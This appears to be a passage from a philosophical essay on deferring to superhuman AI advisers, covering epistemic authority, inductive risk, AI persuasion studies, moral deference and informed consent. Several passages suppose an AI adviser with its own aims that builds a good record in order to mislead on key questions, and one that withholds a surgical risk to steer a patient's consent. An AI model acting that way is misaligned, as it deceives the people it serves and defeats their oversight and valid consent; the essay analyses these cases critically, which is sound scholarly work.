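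The main argument for preemption comes from Raz and concerns track records. Someone who gives an expert's opinion extra weight but sometimes overrules it will match the expert's accuracy when she follows it and do worse when she doesn't. To do as well as the expert, she has to follow the advice every time. Zagzebski also draws on experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to predict green 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time, whereas rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

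Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, also defends preemption but finds this argument inadequate. An adviser who is better than me may still be bad, like a student who is only slightly less confused than I am. And someone deciding what to believe can suspend judgment, which isn't really an option for someone deciding whether to sell shares, since not deciding amounts to keeping them. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the novice should then do the same.

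Keren prefers to base preemption on trust. Parents who trust a babysitter see a reason not to put cameras around the house, and someone who trusts a speaker likewise sees a reason not to check what she says against all the other evidence. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, answers that trust comes in degrees, and that people can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance entirely. The minister has good reason to want checks on her adviser, so she can hardly begin from the kind of trust Keren describes.

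On the rival total-evidence view, an expert's word is evidence, possibly very strong, to weigh with everything else. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares this to what jurors do with expert witnesses. Her main objection to preemption is that it leaves people unable to reject outrageous advice. Zagzebski replies with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the doctor less than he trusts his own belief that this is too many, so he stops treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey says the patient is just weighing evidence, because the prescription looks absurd only in light of evidence he was supposed to have set aside.

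Experts can also be unaware of something the layman knows. Jäger retells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, named a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him, although he may have had good reasons for his own route that the instructor had never considered. Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's word and a separate reason together support a belief better than the authority's word alone. Defenders of preemption answer that the expert has often considered the layman's reasons already, so adding them would count them twice.

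### A thousand yes-or-no questions

A numerical example shows how much this dispute matters in practice. Suppose the minister and her adviser each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the river will pass a certain mark this month. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Whichever answer is true, the adviser is right 95% of the time and the minister 70%, and their errors are independent.

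| | Minister right | Minister wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 665 | 285 |
| Adviser wrong | 35 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the adviser is right on 285 of them, or 89%. If she always follows it, she will be right on 950 of the 1,000 questions. If she overrides it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right on only 825. If she makes the mistake people make with the coloured lights, and overrides it in a random 11% of disagreements to match the share in which she is right, she will be right on about 923.

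Weighing the evidence properly leads to the same action. The adviser's verdict favours its answer by 19 to 1, and her own judgment favours the opposite answer by 7 to 3, so the odds are about 8 to 1 that the adviser is right. To reject the adviser's answer, she would need evidence against it stronger than 19 to 1. She will sometimes have such evidence. Suppose the adviser says that the valley road is open, but a police officer at the bridge tells her that it has just collapsed. If such reports are right 99% of the time, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the road is closed.

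On the total-evidence view, the officer's report outweighs the advice. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, would instead say the question falls outside the adviser's authority, because the officer can settle it at least as well by looking. Jäger finds this odd, because it implies that an astronomer loses her authority over a prediction even when a layman looks up and confirms it. But on both accounts, the minister acts as the adviser says unless her evidence on this question is stronger than the adviser's.

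Weighing rarely changes what she does, but it changes how sure she should be. When she and the adviser agree, they are right 98% of the time, and when they disagree, the adviser is right 89% of the time. With preemption, she would be 95% confident in both cases. If she will take an irreversible step only when she is at least 90% sure, weighing would make her wait whenever she disagreed with the adviser. Weighing works only if she forms her own opinion before she hears the advice.

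She could also take Keren's option and suspend judgment on all 320 disagreements. She would then hold 15 false beliefs instead of 50, but she would give up 285 true beliefs to avoid the other 35 false ones. A scholar might accept that, but a minister who suspends belief still has to make a decision, because leaving the families where they are is one of the options. She may therefore have to act on advice she does not fully believe.

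Rationally believing the advice would not equip the minister to defend it. Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely on a competent colleague's word. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer the patient's questions, and Lackey thinks an expert should not flatly assert a diagnosis on that basis. The minister would be in much the same position when she told the valley's families to leave, except that she could not check the advice herself, as Matilda could by looking at the scans.

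### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems can be authorities where they have proved more reliable than people, but argues that AI strengthens three standard objections to preemption. First, any expert may overlook something a layperson knows, but people are especially likely to assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken it into account. Second, preemption can trap people in communities with bad authorities. AI adds to this danger because it can shape what people see without their noticing, and it shows none of the hesitation that might warn them. Third, people who preempt stop relying on their own reasons, and a system that returns only a verdict gives them no reasons to replace those.

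The points about hesitation and missing reasons apply better to a program that labels X-rays than to a language model, which can express doubt and will give reasons at length. The danger with a language model is that people will assume the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

Lange would have people defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four conditions:

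- **Domain mismatch:** the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems would easily qualify for this default deference, although some medical imaging systems come close.

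The minister can apply some of this without following the adviser's reasoning. She can ask whether anyone has tested the adviser on resettlements as well as on floods. But a general-purpose adviser's competence has no clear limits, and it may take an expert to see that this valley differs from every case tested. Recurring errors in flood forecasts will show up within a few years, but those in resettlement advice may take decades to appear.

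She can easily notice a conflict, but her engineers no longer count as comparably reliable, so only another AI system could meet that condition. If another system did disagree, she would have a reason to believe neither, and she would still have to decide about the valley.

Novel evidence looks the most promising, because she can tell the adviser what she knows and ask again, as Lange suggests. If the adviser changes its recommendation, she has learned something, but if it doesn't, she cannot tell whether it gave the new fact its proper weight. She is then in the same position as Hardwig's layman, who can raise an objection but has to let the expert judge it.

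Lange hopes that watching for these conditions will preserve people's own expertise. That seems doubtful if people rarely find a condition they can act on. The conditions are still useful, but mostly for catching failures that an outsider can see.

### What the sums leave out

The minister's errors and her adviser's may not be independent, especially if she relies on the same records or on briefings that it wrote. If she is also wrong on all 50 questions that it gets wrong, they agree on 750 questions and are right on 700 of them, or 93%. When they agree, she should therefore be slightly less confident than the adviser's record alone would make her. But overriding the adviser at random when they disagree would still make her right less often. However their errors overlap, the adviser is right in 250 more of their disagreements than she is, because that is the difference between their scores.

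Overriding the adviser improves the minister's decisions only if she can recognise a kind of question on which she does better. There may be one, because the adviser's 95% accuracy is an average. An adviser that is right on 96% of ordinary questions but only 40% of questions about one rare type of flood will still be right about 95% of the time if those floods make up 2% of all questions. If the minister is still right about those floods 70% of the time, she should trust her own judgement on them, provided she can tell when she is facing one.

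The example also assumes that errors are accidents, which fall on trivial and important questions alike. An adviser with aims of its own could answer 950 questions correctly and mislead her on the 50 that mattered to those aims. Its good record would not reassure anyone who suspected this, because it would need a good record to gain the influence to mislead her. Hardwig's layman could at least hope that a dishonest expert's colleagues would expose the dishonesty.

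Some questions, such as what a village is worth, have no agreed answer to score the adviser's answers against, so the minister has no 95% figure to start from on those questions.

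## Whether people can keep the choice of ends and leave the means to experts

The most popular answer to the problem of expert advice is that people should choose the ends of public policy and leave the means to experts. On this view, the water minister and the voters would decide what matters and how much, including what a village is worth, and her adviser would work out how to achieve those ends.

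Thomas Christiano develops this division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose the aims of their society and the trade-offs between them, while politicians, officials and experts devise laws to achieve those aims. Citizens don't need to understand the laws to be in charge, as long as everyone else faithfully pursues what they chose. A taxi passenger is in charge of her journey in this sense, even if she doesn't know the roads.

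Max Weber drew a similar line between officials and politicians in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). A good official, he said, carries out an order he thinks mistaken as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, while a politician takes personal responsibility for the policy. But Weber doubted that politicians could keep control of their officials, and elsewhere compared a politician in charge of trained officials to an amateur among experts.

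In the dam case, telling the adviser to keep people safe and preserve the villages would be useless, because the two aims conflict. The voters would have to say how much danger they would accept to keep a village together. The adviser could then compare raising the dam, resettlement and doing nothing, and recommend whichever best fitted their answer. The minister still couldn't follow its reasoning, but its mistakes would be about facts, and people could discover some of them by watching what the river did.

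### How values get into the means

Suppose the ministry asks the adviser whether the valley is safe, which looks like a factual question. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot answer such questions without making value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

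Setting the threshold for calling the valley unsafe means weighing lives against homes. Suppose a great flood would kill 200 people, and resettlement would uproot 2,000. Let *p* be the chance of such a flood in the next thirty years, and suppose that uprooting the 2,000 is as bad as *h* deaths. Ignoring all other harms, staying is worse than moving when 200*p* is greater than *h*, so the threshold for *p* is *h*/200. Someone who thinks the uprooting is as bad as two deaths will set the threshold at 1%, and someone who thinks it is as bad as twenty will set it at 10%. If both accept that the chance of a flood is 4%, the first will call the valley unsafe and the second will call it safe.

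Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The adviser would report 4% and leave the threshold to the minister. But Heather Douglas pointed out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion, for example when pathologists decide whether a borderline growth in a rat's liver counts as a tumour. The adviser's 4% might depend on how much weight it gave to an old flood recorded only in a church chronicle. If the estimate is 6% with that flood and 3% without it, and the minister's threshold is 5%, then the choice to include or exclude the flood determines what happens to the valley.

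The adviser could report both figures. That works well for one doubtful flood, but a superhuman adviser's estimate might depend on thousands of such choices, and the ministry would have to trust it to pick out the ones that mattered. Alternatively, voters could say how many needless resettlements they would accept to avoid one missed disaster, and the adviser could make all its technical choices accordingly. Inductive risk therefore doesn't show that experts have to supply the values, but it does show that the people's values must guide much technical work that they will never see.

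The adviser would also have to apply the trade-off it was given. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested how far language models change their recommendations when circumstances change. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, such as whether a food company should halt production when contamination is below the legal limit but rising. He put each dilemma to the models 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times each under pressure from shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition from rivals.

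Park compared versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from before and after alignment training, in which a developer trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. When the earlier version had at first favoured the cautious option, pressure reversed its recommendation 67% of the time, compared with 9% for the trained version. Pressure reversed 25% of such recommendations from GPT-5 mini and under 2% from Claude Haiku 4.5. Training also changed whose interests came first. Asked to rank five groups in eight company decisions, the earlier version of Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. The trained version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time.

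Some of this rigidity is welcome, since few people want an adviser that tolerates contaminated food because a rival is gaining ground. Park's prompts also applied pressure, which differs from a considered instruction by someone entitled to give it, and more capable models might respond differently. But if the minister's adviser had similar training, it might never recommend leaving the families where they are, however much the voters valued the villages. The minister would see only the recommendation to resettle them, and could easily mistake the developer's priorities for a finding about the river.

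### How the options shape the aims

People often work out what they want by learning what their options are. A family that refuses to leave the valley may change its mind after learning that the whole village could move together, and a voter who wants to raise the dam may lose interest when she hears the price. Henry Richardson argues in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that citizens properly revise their ends as they deliberate about means. If he is right, they can't settle their aims once and leave the rest to an expert. They need the expert's account of the options to form their aims, which lets the expert influence the aims it is supposed to serve.

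Experiments suggest that this influence could be large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group.

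The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of its original effect.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Instructing them to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. About 30% of the most persuasive versions' claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made them persuasive, because telling one model to invent information did not significantly increase its effect.

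Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

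In these experiments people rated policies, and a person's view of a policy depends on both her aims and her beliefs about the facts. Someone who comes to support a new tax after hearing what it would pay for may still have the same aims. The experiments therefore don't show that AI can change what people ultimately care about. The AI was also told to persuade, and the minister's adviser may not be. But an honest adviser explaining the options would also make many relevant claims, and the minister would have trouble telling whether it was informing or steering her.

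People also ask AI for value judgments without any researcher prompting them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from about a week in December 2025. The team, which included staff from Anthropic, Claude's developer, looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about society and culture.

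In the cases that involved values, users typically asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and rarely disputed the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm rather than actual harm. They confirmed no case of a user adopting values that were not her own, but they could have confirmed one only if the user had said so in the same conversation. Still, the division of labour assumes that people want to keep the choice of ends, and some of these users were trying to hand that choice to the AI.

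The minister can partly protect herself. She could ask the voters to state their priorities before the adviser describes any options, and then expect them to be able to explain any later change. She could also ask for the best case for each option before she hears a recommendation. Neither step would help if the adviser left an option out.

### Predicting a choice and making it

An adviser might also know people's considered aims better than they do. These are the aims people would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. A voter who demands that the valley stay as it is might find, on reflection, that he cares more about his grandchildren's safety. If the adviser can predict this, it may seem that experts should choose the ends too.

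Some researchers would use such predictions in politics. A digital twin is a model of a particular person that predicts how she would answer new questions. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a related system in which every citizen has an AI agent trained to reflect her views. The agent would read every bill and vote on it for her, and she could decide how much freedom to give it and step in whenever she liked. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer and hopes that it would make direct democracy possible in large societies. She thinks the most pressing objection is that powerful people would have to set up a system that took away their power.

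These predictions can already be quite good. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes an experiment in which 84% of participants said that a statement chosen for them with AI captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But even very accurate twins could get a vote wrong. Suppose 52% of a large electorate support resettlement and 48% oppose it. If the twins misread 10% of the people on each side, they will still vote for resettlement, by 51.6% to 48.4%. If they misread 10% of supporters but only 2% of opponents, they will vote against it, by 52.2% to 47.8%, even though they read 94% of voters correctly.

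Better twins could solve that problem, but predicting a choice, even perfectly, is different from making it. A woman may know for certain that her husband would agree to sell their house, but the buyer still needs his signature. Signing commits him to the sale and makes him answerable for it, and he can change his mind until he signs.

Lazar and Manuali also value, partly for its own sake, the way citizens change their views by arguing with people who disagree with them. Digital twins that extrapolate from a survey leave this out. People who lose to a set of opaque predictions also have less reason to accept the result than the losers of an ordinary vote, who can see how they lost.

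A defender of twins could answer that a good one would predict how a debate would change its owner's views, but nobody could check that prediction if the debate never took place. If a twin voted against its owner's stated wishes because it predicted she would have changed her mind, she couldn't tell it from a twin that someone had tampered with.

The case for twins is stronger when they act as advisers. A twin could tell its owner that she would probably oppose a bill, explain why, and leave her to vote. The political economist Andrew Hall hopes for something similar in *Building Political Superintelligence*. By political superintelligence he means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions to see the facts, understand trade-offs and contest power. Some would inform people, and others would act as their delegates, following council meetings and suggesting how to vote. Hall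 also wants binding rules for the companies that own the technology. If the valley's families each had an adviser as good as the minister's, they could challenge the ministry's account of their options.

Hall's own research shows how far off this is. AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website but little from established newspapers. AI agents changed their stated political views after he gave them repetitive work. In another experiment, small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal reversed an AI's advice on how to vote. Hall also asks whether an agent would file a complaint against the company that built it.

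He treats these as design problems, and several probably are. But equally good advisers for everyone would only narrow the gap between the families and the ministry, and each family would still have an adviser it couldn't check.

### Whether people may defer on moral questions

The division of labour rests on the assumption that people should make up their own minds about ends. But since people defer to experts about facts, they might reasonably defer to them about right and wrong too.

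Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers moral claims that come without reasons, which she calls pure moral testimony. She accepts that a person could gain knowledge by trusting such a claim, but argues that she would not usually gain moral understanding, a grasp of why the claim is true. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can, in the right circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
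2. explain why in her own words;
3. conclude from the reasons that it is wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case;
5. supply the right reasons when she knows only that it is wrong;
6. supply the right reasons in a similar case.

These abilities take practice, like riding a bicycle, and nobody acquires them just by hearing the answer. Hills thinks they matter partly because people need them to judge new cases. If the minister believes that it would be wrong to leave the families below the dam, but doesn't understand why, she may decide correctly about this valley and not know what to do about a village whose residents knowingly settled beside a volcano. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, so a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing,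 but his action has no moral worth.

She has no objection to advice that comes with reasons, as long as the person receiving it assesses them. A language model can supply reasons, so the minister may not have to rely on pure testimony. If the minister can follow the adviser's moral argument, she can make the judgment herself, but otherwise the argument is no more use to her than a bare verdict. It is unclear how often she would be unable to follow it. The case against slavery needed courage and persistence, but almost anyone could follow its central argument.

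Other philosophers dispute how much Hills's list shows. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the list is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. A minister could do everything on the list and still not understand something that a woman who has lost her home does. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields at most knowledge, but denies that this makes relying on testimony bad.

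David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference* and *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014), arguing that people sometimes have a duty to defer. Other things being equal, they ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If the minister would wrong someone in 30 of 100 such decisions when using her own judgment, but in only 10 when following a moral expert, insisting on her own judgment would expose other people to needless wrongs. Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and traces this to the emotions that moral judgments usually involve. People want the minister to care about the families themselves, not only about doing whatever turns out to be right.

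Hills and Enoch disagree less than they seem to. Hills accepts that some people should do as a better judge tells them, and Enoch accepts that the unease about moral deference needs explaining. Robert Howell takes a middle position in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*. He allows that people who can learn a moral fact only by deferring should perhaps almost always defer, although it would have been better to learn it without deferring.

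In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen suggests, more practically, that people should defer on moral questions only when the matter is urgent, and should think it through for themselves afterwards if they can. He thinks forming a moral belief on someone's word is usually less troubling than still holding it on that basis twenty years later. On this view, the minister could follow the adviser's verdict on whom to rescue first while the water was rising. Resettlement can wait, and she and the voters should think it through before deciding, because doing so afterwards would not bring the villages back.

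Experiments raise doubts about whether people would do that thinking. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people with or without an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found instead that AI recommendations with reasoning influenced moral judgments about as much as human social pressure did, while those without reasoning had less influence. The second finding is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that people understood the reasons. In interviews, many of those who had seen the AI's reasoning mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority, which suggests that some were deferring to it.

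Enoch's argument also faces the problem Viehoff raised, that a whole people would have to identify the same moral expert. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider whether moral experts or the people affected should set the values of AI systems. Because reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether there are correct answers, nobody can justify imposing a set of values just by showing that they are true. Advocates of democratic methods hope that giving everyone affected a say will justify the values chosen. Steingrüber and Baum are not sure that it can, and suggest combining expert and democratic approaches.

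One proposal breaks a decision into identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and the public could then share the work without dividing it into ends and means. The adviser might point out a reason everyone had missed, such as how the villagers' arrival would affect the towns that received them. The public would decide how much that mattered, and the adviser would apply their answer to the three options. The voters would still have to decide whose answer counted most, because the 2,000 people in the valley may give their homes far more weight than the millions who would pay for a higher dam would.

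## How much a person must understand to give valid consent

A modern patient who knows nothing about medicine can veto treatment that many experts recommend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out. The ancient comparison between ruling and medicine assumed that sick people do as their doctors tell them. Because patients can now refuse, bioethicists have spent decades asking what a person must understand before she can permit something she isn't qualified to judge.

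Suppose a woman has a tumour in her liver. Her hospital's AI adviser, which has outperformed the hospital's specialists for years, recommends removing half the liver, although drugs are also an option. Nobody at the hospital can follow its reasoning. The surgeon needs her valid consent to release him from his duty not to cut her open. Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements. She must have the capacity to decide, the hospital must disclose the relevant facts, and she must understand them, choose voluntarily and authorise the operation.

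### Permission and signatures

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp say that people use "informed consent" in two senses. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives a professional permission to proceed, with substantial understanding and largely free of other people's control. The other is effective consent, which satisfies the rules set by the law or the hospital. In their example, Carol, who is 19, gives a kidney to her injured twin after long discussions with the transplant team. She knows what she is doing and autonomously authorises the operation, but her consent is not effective because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is 21.

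A patient can also sign a consent form without authorising the treatment. Health professionals sometimes talk of "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature. Faden and Beauchamp compare some patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. Patients who authorise a treatment take on some responsibility for it and lend the doctor their authority to carry it out. The woman with the tumour might sign because she has decided to rely on the adviser's record, or because everyone in the room seems to expect it. The form would look the same in either case, as it would for an official who approves an AI recommendation.

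### What participants in medical research understand

People often do poorly on tests of whether they understood what they consented to. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021) cites a study of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. In that study, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested had already been proved the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Most patients (64%) did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

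In one study of consent to biobanks, which store tissue samples for research, a panel of experts agreed on the facts that people had to understand to give valid consent. A third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after going over the information again and retaking a test on them. After seeing this result, over 30% of the panel's members were unwilling to exclude people who had missed certain facts on the panel's own list.

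Experimenting on competent adults without valid consent is a serious wrong. If consent was void for every volunteer who understood less than the official guidelines imply they should, researchers should have stopped a great many trials, and hardly anyone has called for that. Either medical research wrongs its volunteers on a large scale, or valid consent requires less understanding than the guidelines imply.

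### How much understanding is enough

On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, people give valid consent only if they understand everything researchers have a duty to tell them. Its defenders say that without this understanding, people can't protect their interests or decide according to what matters to them.

Millum and Bromwich reply with a pair of cases. In one, a drug has a risk that nobody has discovered. A volunteer can validly consent to take it after hearing about the known risks and the possibility of others. In the other, the researcher knows about the extra risk but doesn't disclose it. The volunteer understands exactly as much as in the first case, but his consent is invalid. The difference must be that the researcher controlled the volunteer's decision by controlling what the volunteer knew.

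In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. They didn't tell the patients what the cells were, because they thought the word "cancer" would cause needless anxiety. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) recounts this case and contrasts the patients with an imaginary volunteer, Dawn, who gets bored with a clear consent form for an asthma study and goes back to watching television. Her consent may be valid, because she had a fair chance to learn the facts.

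Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) argues that disclosure exists to prevent illegitimate control. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The person consenting has to understand much less, only that he is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. In the paper's example, a patient agrees to let a doctor "draw" his blood because he thinks she wants to sketch it, so he hasn't given her permission to use a needle. If he had understood that she wanted to take blood with a needle, he could have consented without knowing the risk of bruising.

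This seems too lenient when the stakes are high. A man could stare out of the window while a doctor explained the dangers of an experimental brain implant, and still meet all three conditions. Millum and Bromwich agree that it would be wrong to enrol him, but they base this on a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the risks grow. This duty gives the right answer, but it also means valid consent is not always enough to justify going ahead.

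Gopal Sreenivasan, in the University of Oxford talk *Waiver or Understanding*, argues against the standard view that valid consent requires understanding the risks disclosed. Many legal systems let patients waive some of the disclosure. For example, a dying woman may have decided to join a trial that offers her last chance, but fear that hearing the details of the risks would scare her off. If she may decline to hear them and still enrol, then understanding them can't be a condition of valid consent. Respect for autonomy supports letting her decline, so it can't also support requiring her to understand them. She does need to know that the trial has a particular balance of risks and benefits, and that she won't know what it is if she declines.

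Sreenivasan's argument leaves room for a compromise, because people might be free to waive knowing some facts but not others. Tom Dougherty defends one in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020). He imagines a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter and a medic who doesn't speak his language. Moving the refugee at once carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers, who could free him safely, carries a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse and kill him. The medic could also prop up the building, but that would crush his foot. She can only convey through gestures that she is offering to move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. She has hidden nothing, and he knows what he is agreeing to, but Dougherty argues that his consent is invalid because people must grasp the major risks and benefits and know that there are alternatives. Dougherty allows them to take responsibility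 for their ignorance of lesser matters if they had a fair chance to learn about them.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a kind of waiver: a patient sets aside particular rights in a controlled way and keeps the rest. They argue that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that patients mainly need ready access to information in case they suspect abuse.

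### Consent to advice that nobody can follow

The woman with the tumour knows that a surgeon will remove half her liver, that she has, say, a 4% chance of dying in the operation, and that she could take drugs instead. She can't understand why the operation is the better choice. On Millum and Bromwich's account, this doesn't make her consent invalid, since she knows what she is permitting. It probably doesn't on Dougherty's account either, because she knows the size of the main risks and the alternative.

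The standard view is harder to satisfy. If she must understand everything she would consider relevant, she probably has to understand the case for operating, which nobody can. Defenders of the view could answer that consent forms list risks, benefits and alternatives, which she understands. But the 4% figure also came from the adviser, and although she knows what it means, her only reason to believe it is the adviser's record. Manson and O'Neill's safeguard would also partly fail, because a patient who suspects something gains little from access to reasoning that no expert can follow.

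Her consent becomes more doubtful if she can't understand the outcome. Suppose the adviser proposed a treatment that would change her memory in ways people have no words for. She could still know she was agreeing to an injection, but Dougherty would want her to know at least roughly how likely and how bad the harms might be. Some philosophers think consent can be valid even without that knowledge, if the patient knows how little she understands and wants the treatment anyway.

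A high standard for understanding doesn't necessarily protect a patient. In Dougherty's example, valid consent is impossible, so the medic has to do whatever is best for the refugee. If people could never validly consent to a superhuman adviser's proposals, the same reasoning would allow someone else to decide what was best for them, and the adviser would be the obvious candidate. But Dougherty also holds that refusing takes less understanding than consenting. The refugee's thumbs-down could count against moving him even though his thumbs-up could not authorise it. Likewise, a patient might be entitled to refuse a proposal that she understood too little to consent to.

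### What the adviser must disclose

Under Millum and Bromwich's test, the hospital must tell the woman that an AI system made the recommendation, that no one there can follow its reasoning, and how the system has performed on cases like hers, because the staff know these things and most patients would expect to hear them. The hospital doesn't have to explain reasoning it can't follow. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, similarly proposes telling patients, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer system has analysed their data and that they can ask for a human to review the result. The woman's hospital should add that its reviewers might be unable to tell whether the recommendation was right.

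*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) casts doubt on whether people can give informed consent to the use of their data in training, because developers often can't explain their models' outputs. But people validly consent to experimental drugs whose effects nobody can fully predict. If Millum and Bromwich are right, ignorance that everyone shares and admits doesn't invalidate consent.

A greater danger is that the adviser has information that the hospital lacks. Suppose it has detected a small risk of lasting confusion after the operation but doesn't mention it, because the woman would be frightened and refuse treatment that would probably save her. The staff are as honest as the researcher who didn't know about the extra risk, but the adviser has done what the doctors in Brooklyn did, for the same kindly reason. Dougherty holds that coercion by a third party can void consent even when the person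 receiving the consent could not have prevented the coercion. Deception by the adviser can plausibly void consent too.

Every adviser has to leave things out, since the woman would learn nothing from a list of ten thousand considerations. An omission matters if it could have changed her decision. She could ask the adviser for the best case against its recommendation, but as with the minister's adviser, that would help only if the answer left out nothing important.

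### "Do what the adviser thinks best"

She could also avoid the details altogether by telling the hospital to do whatever the adviser thinks best. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all her medical decisions, although they think this is uncommon. Most bioethicists dislike such carte blanche consent and encourage patients to decide as they go along.

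Whether an instruction such as "do what you think best" is specific enough depends on what the person giving it can imagine the adviser doing. Dougherty discusses someone who agrees to let a friend surprise him. He has a rough idea of the surprises friends plan, and he could fairly complain if this one was a punch. Similarly, a patient who tells her family doctor to do what he thinks best is probably thinking of pills, tests and perhaps an operation. A superhuman adviser might recommend something she had never imagined. Her open-ended consent will cover less of what an adviser does as the adviser becomes more inventive.

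She can reduce this problem by setting limits, for example by ruling out anything irreversible unless the hospital asks her first. Software practitioners think similarly about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that when practitioners decided what to permit, they cared about the scope of a permission, whether they could undo an action, and whether they could find out afterwards what had happened. The paper recommends that systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. Undoing an action is much easier in software than in surgery, so a patient has even more reason to set her limits in advance.

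She should also say what she means by "best", since she might accept a shorter life to avoid months in hospital.

### Consent that stays in force

Standing consent stays in force until the person withdraws it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as relatively easy to accept when a patient asks her doctors to decide for her unless she asks to take over again. It treats letting people give up the power to withdraw as more doubtful, and suggests that nobody can waive the right to leave a clinical trial.

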